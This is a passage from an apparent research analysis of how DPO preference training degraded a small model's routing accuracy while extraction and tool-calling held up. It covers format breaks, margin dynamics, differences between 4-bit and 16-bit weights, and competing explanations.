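Lenient scoring can hide a problem too, because software may need output in an exact form. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, asked Gemma 2 9B to answer GSM8K questions in JSON. It solved 88.4% of them but put every answer inside markdown code marks, so a strict JSON parser could not read any. Yuan's scoring accepts JSON inside such marks, so its extraction score shows that the model still found the right information. But a program that looks up sections by the exact name "Item 1" could have stopped working.

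A developer can sometimes fix formatting errors afterwards. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports that the variant made more of these errors. Checking each answer's format, then extracting the number or asking the model again, raised the variant's GSM8K score from 62.8 to 65.3.

### Two kinds of routing error

No such rule could fix the routing answers. Yuan counted a routing answer as a format break if it did not begin with one of the five labels, and as a content error if it began with the wrong one. Many of the format breaks were invented labels made from words in the question, such as `TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2`. These have the capitals and underscores of a real label, but a program that accepts only the five labels could not use them.

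The next table shows scores on the three tasks during training, averaged over the eight runs. Yuan saved the middle checkpoints when the scaled margin reached about 1, 3 and 5, so their step numbers vary between runs.

| Steps | Scaled margin | Extraction | Tool calls | Routing | Routing format breaks | Routing content errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 93.8 | – | – |
| 20 | 0.75 | 98.8 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
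| 24–30 | 1.09 | 99.5 | 93.9 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| 84–98 | 3.12 | 98.8 | 89.1 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| 112–138 | 5.13 | 97.9 | 93.0 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| 180 | 6.73 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

Format breaks rose sharply around a scaled margin of 3 and then fell by almost half, while content errors kept rising. The small recovery in routing accuracy near the end therefore came from the model inventing fewer labels, even though it chose the wrong valid label more often.

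Forcing the model to pick one of the five labels would remove every format break. Even if every answer that had broken the format then became correct, final accuracy would be only 74%, almost 20 points below the baseline, so most of the loss came from choosing the wrong category.

Routing lost points at least as fast before Yuan's "damage window" (scaled margins between 1 and 3) as during it. It lost 8.6 points in the first 20 steps, or 0.43 per step, and 23 points over the window's roughly 63 steps, or about 0.37 per step. Yuan notes that the learning rate started at its full value instead of increasing gradually, as is usual, which may explain some of the early loss.

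The table also shows that the measured loss depends on when training stops. The average tool-call score was almost 10 points below the baseline in the middle of training, when one run had fallen to 76.9%, but it recovered to within 4 points. Routing recovered unevenly across runs, with final scores ranging from 48.8% to 76.9%, so a study with only one run could have reported a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45.

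### Where the margin came from

By the end of training, the average log-probability per token had risen by only 0.05 for the chosen answers and fallen by 14.2 for the rejected ones, making a typical rejected token over a million times less likely. At every checkpoint, the change in the rejected answers' log-probability accounted for at least 96% of the margin.

The retention term probably kept the likelihood of the chosen answers high, although Yuan did not train a model without it for comparison. Preventing likelihood displacement on the training pairs was not enough to protect routing.

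The margin measures only changes in the answers in the pairs, so it doesn't show that pushing down the rejected answers caused the damage. Training on the chosen answers also changes the shared weights and could have contributed. The next table uses made-up changes in log-probability.

| Part of the training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Correct routing label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the rejected answer down | −1.0 | −14.0 | −0.2 |
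| Keeping the chosen answer up | +1.0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | 0 | −14.0 | −1.0 |

In this example, the whole margin comes from the rejected answer, but four fifths of the harm to routing comes from training on the chosen one. This is possible here because the retention term trains the model to imitate long analyses. Two control experiments, one without the retention term and one with only that term, would help separate the causes.

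The margin is also a poor indicator of remaining ability. Between the checkpoint at a scaled margin of about 3 and the end of training, the margin more than doubled while routing accuracy rose by 5 points. *The Viscosity of Logic* reports a correlation of −0.91 between margin and logic ability in its $\beta$ comparison on Llama-2-7B.

Yuan also measured the log-probability of the correct test answers. It fell by 0.15 per token on extraction, 1.04 on tool calls and 1.47 on routing. The tasks rank in the same order by loss of accuracy, but routing's loss of accuracy was almost nine times as large as that of tool calls, while its fall in log-probability was only 1.4 times as large.

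This can happen because the model always wrote its most probable token. If a correct token falls from 90% to 32%, the model still writes it as long as no other token gets more than 32%. For the extraction task, Yuan compared the correct answers with copies that had the wrong section or ticker. The wrong answers lost two to three and a half times as much log-probability, so the correct answers' lead in log-probability grew even though they became less likely. Yuan suggests that the squeezing effect may have moved probability towards the correct answers. Yuan did not make the same comparison for tool calls or routing.

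### A failed prediction and the effect of 4-bit weights

Yuan predicted that style pairs would have a larger average margin than tool pairs at every checkpoint, measured on 98 pairs held out of training. The prediction failed, and how it failed depended on the numerical precision of the model's stored weights.

To save memory, Yuan trained the adapters on a quantised copy of the model, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Rounding the weights changes the model slightly. Yuan later loaded the same adapters onto the original 16-bit weights and measured the margins again.

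| Checkpoint | Style pairs, 4-bit | Tool pairs, 4-bit | Style pairs, 16-bit | Tool pairs, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of about 1 | 0.78 | 1.47 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Margin of about 3 | 2.62 | 3.43 | 1.88 | 2.85 |
| Margin of about 5 | 5.44 | 4.02 | 2.44 | 3.30 |
| End of training | 7.92 | 4.75 | 2.32 | 3.87 |

The prediction was right at only the last two checkpoints with 4-bit weights and at none of the four with 16-bit weights. At the end of training, the style margin was 3.4 times as large with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, while the tool margin was only 1.2 times as large. The rejected style answers are much longer than the rejected tool calls and also differ in content, so it is unclear why the style margin differed more between the two precisions.

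A margin threshold for stopping training that works in one setup could be badly wrong in another. On the training pairs, the 4-bit margin reached 3 after about 90 steps, while the 16-bit margin was still 2.95 at step 180.

A large gap in margins doesn't necessarily mean a large gap in ability. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, in separate runs on 4-bit and 16-bit weights, and got similar results on five benchmarks. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the scores were 52.5% and 50.0%. Yuan tested the three tasks only with 4-bit weights, so a developer who trains with 4-bit weights and releases a 16-bit model can't assume the same routing loss.

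### Does a clash of formats explain the damage?

Yuan suggests that a task degrades most when its format conflicts with the style that the preference pairs reward. About 69% of the training pairs favoured long analytical answers, but routing requires a single label. Routing lost the most in all eight runs, and extraction lost less than tool calls in six of them.

However, three tasks can be ranked in only six ways, so a wrong theory has a one-in-six chance of predicting the observed order. Yuan did not measure how strongly each format clashes with the style pairs, and acknowledges that the explanation is unproven. The model also kept its extraction ability, even though extraction, too, requires a short, rigid answer with no analysis.

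Most of the final errors were valid labels for the wrong category, and Yuan found that the invented labels kept the right form. These errors don't look like a clash of styles, because if the preference for long answers had taken over, the model should have started writing analyses instead of labels.

Familiar content may have protected performance on extraction, since at least 81 of the task's 160 items asked about a company and section that also appeared in the preference data. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because extraction mostly involves copying details from a passage, while routing requires judging what kind of question someone is asking.

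Another possibility is that routing depended on what the model had recently learned in SFT. The SFT data included 130 routing examples and 276 tool calls but nothing in the extraction format. The preference data still included tool calls but not routing, so routing was the only one of the three skills that was taught in SFT and not rehearsed in preference training. Similarly, DPO on conversations lowered HellaSwag scores only in a model that had just been trained on HellaSwag. This explanation would be much weaker if the model was already good at routing before SFT, but Yuan reports no scores from that stage.

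All of this evidence comes from one small model, trained with adapters on synthetic pairs that were easy to tell apart. Human preferences between two similar answers could have quite different effects. Yuan has released the code, preference pairs, tests and all 40 saved adapters, so other researchers can try some of the missing comparisons with little compute. Testing the original model on routing would require no training. Adding a few dozen routing examples to the preference stage, without changing the style pairs, would show whether rehearsal is enough to preserve routing ability.
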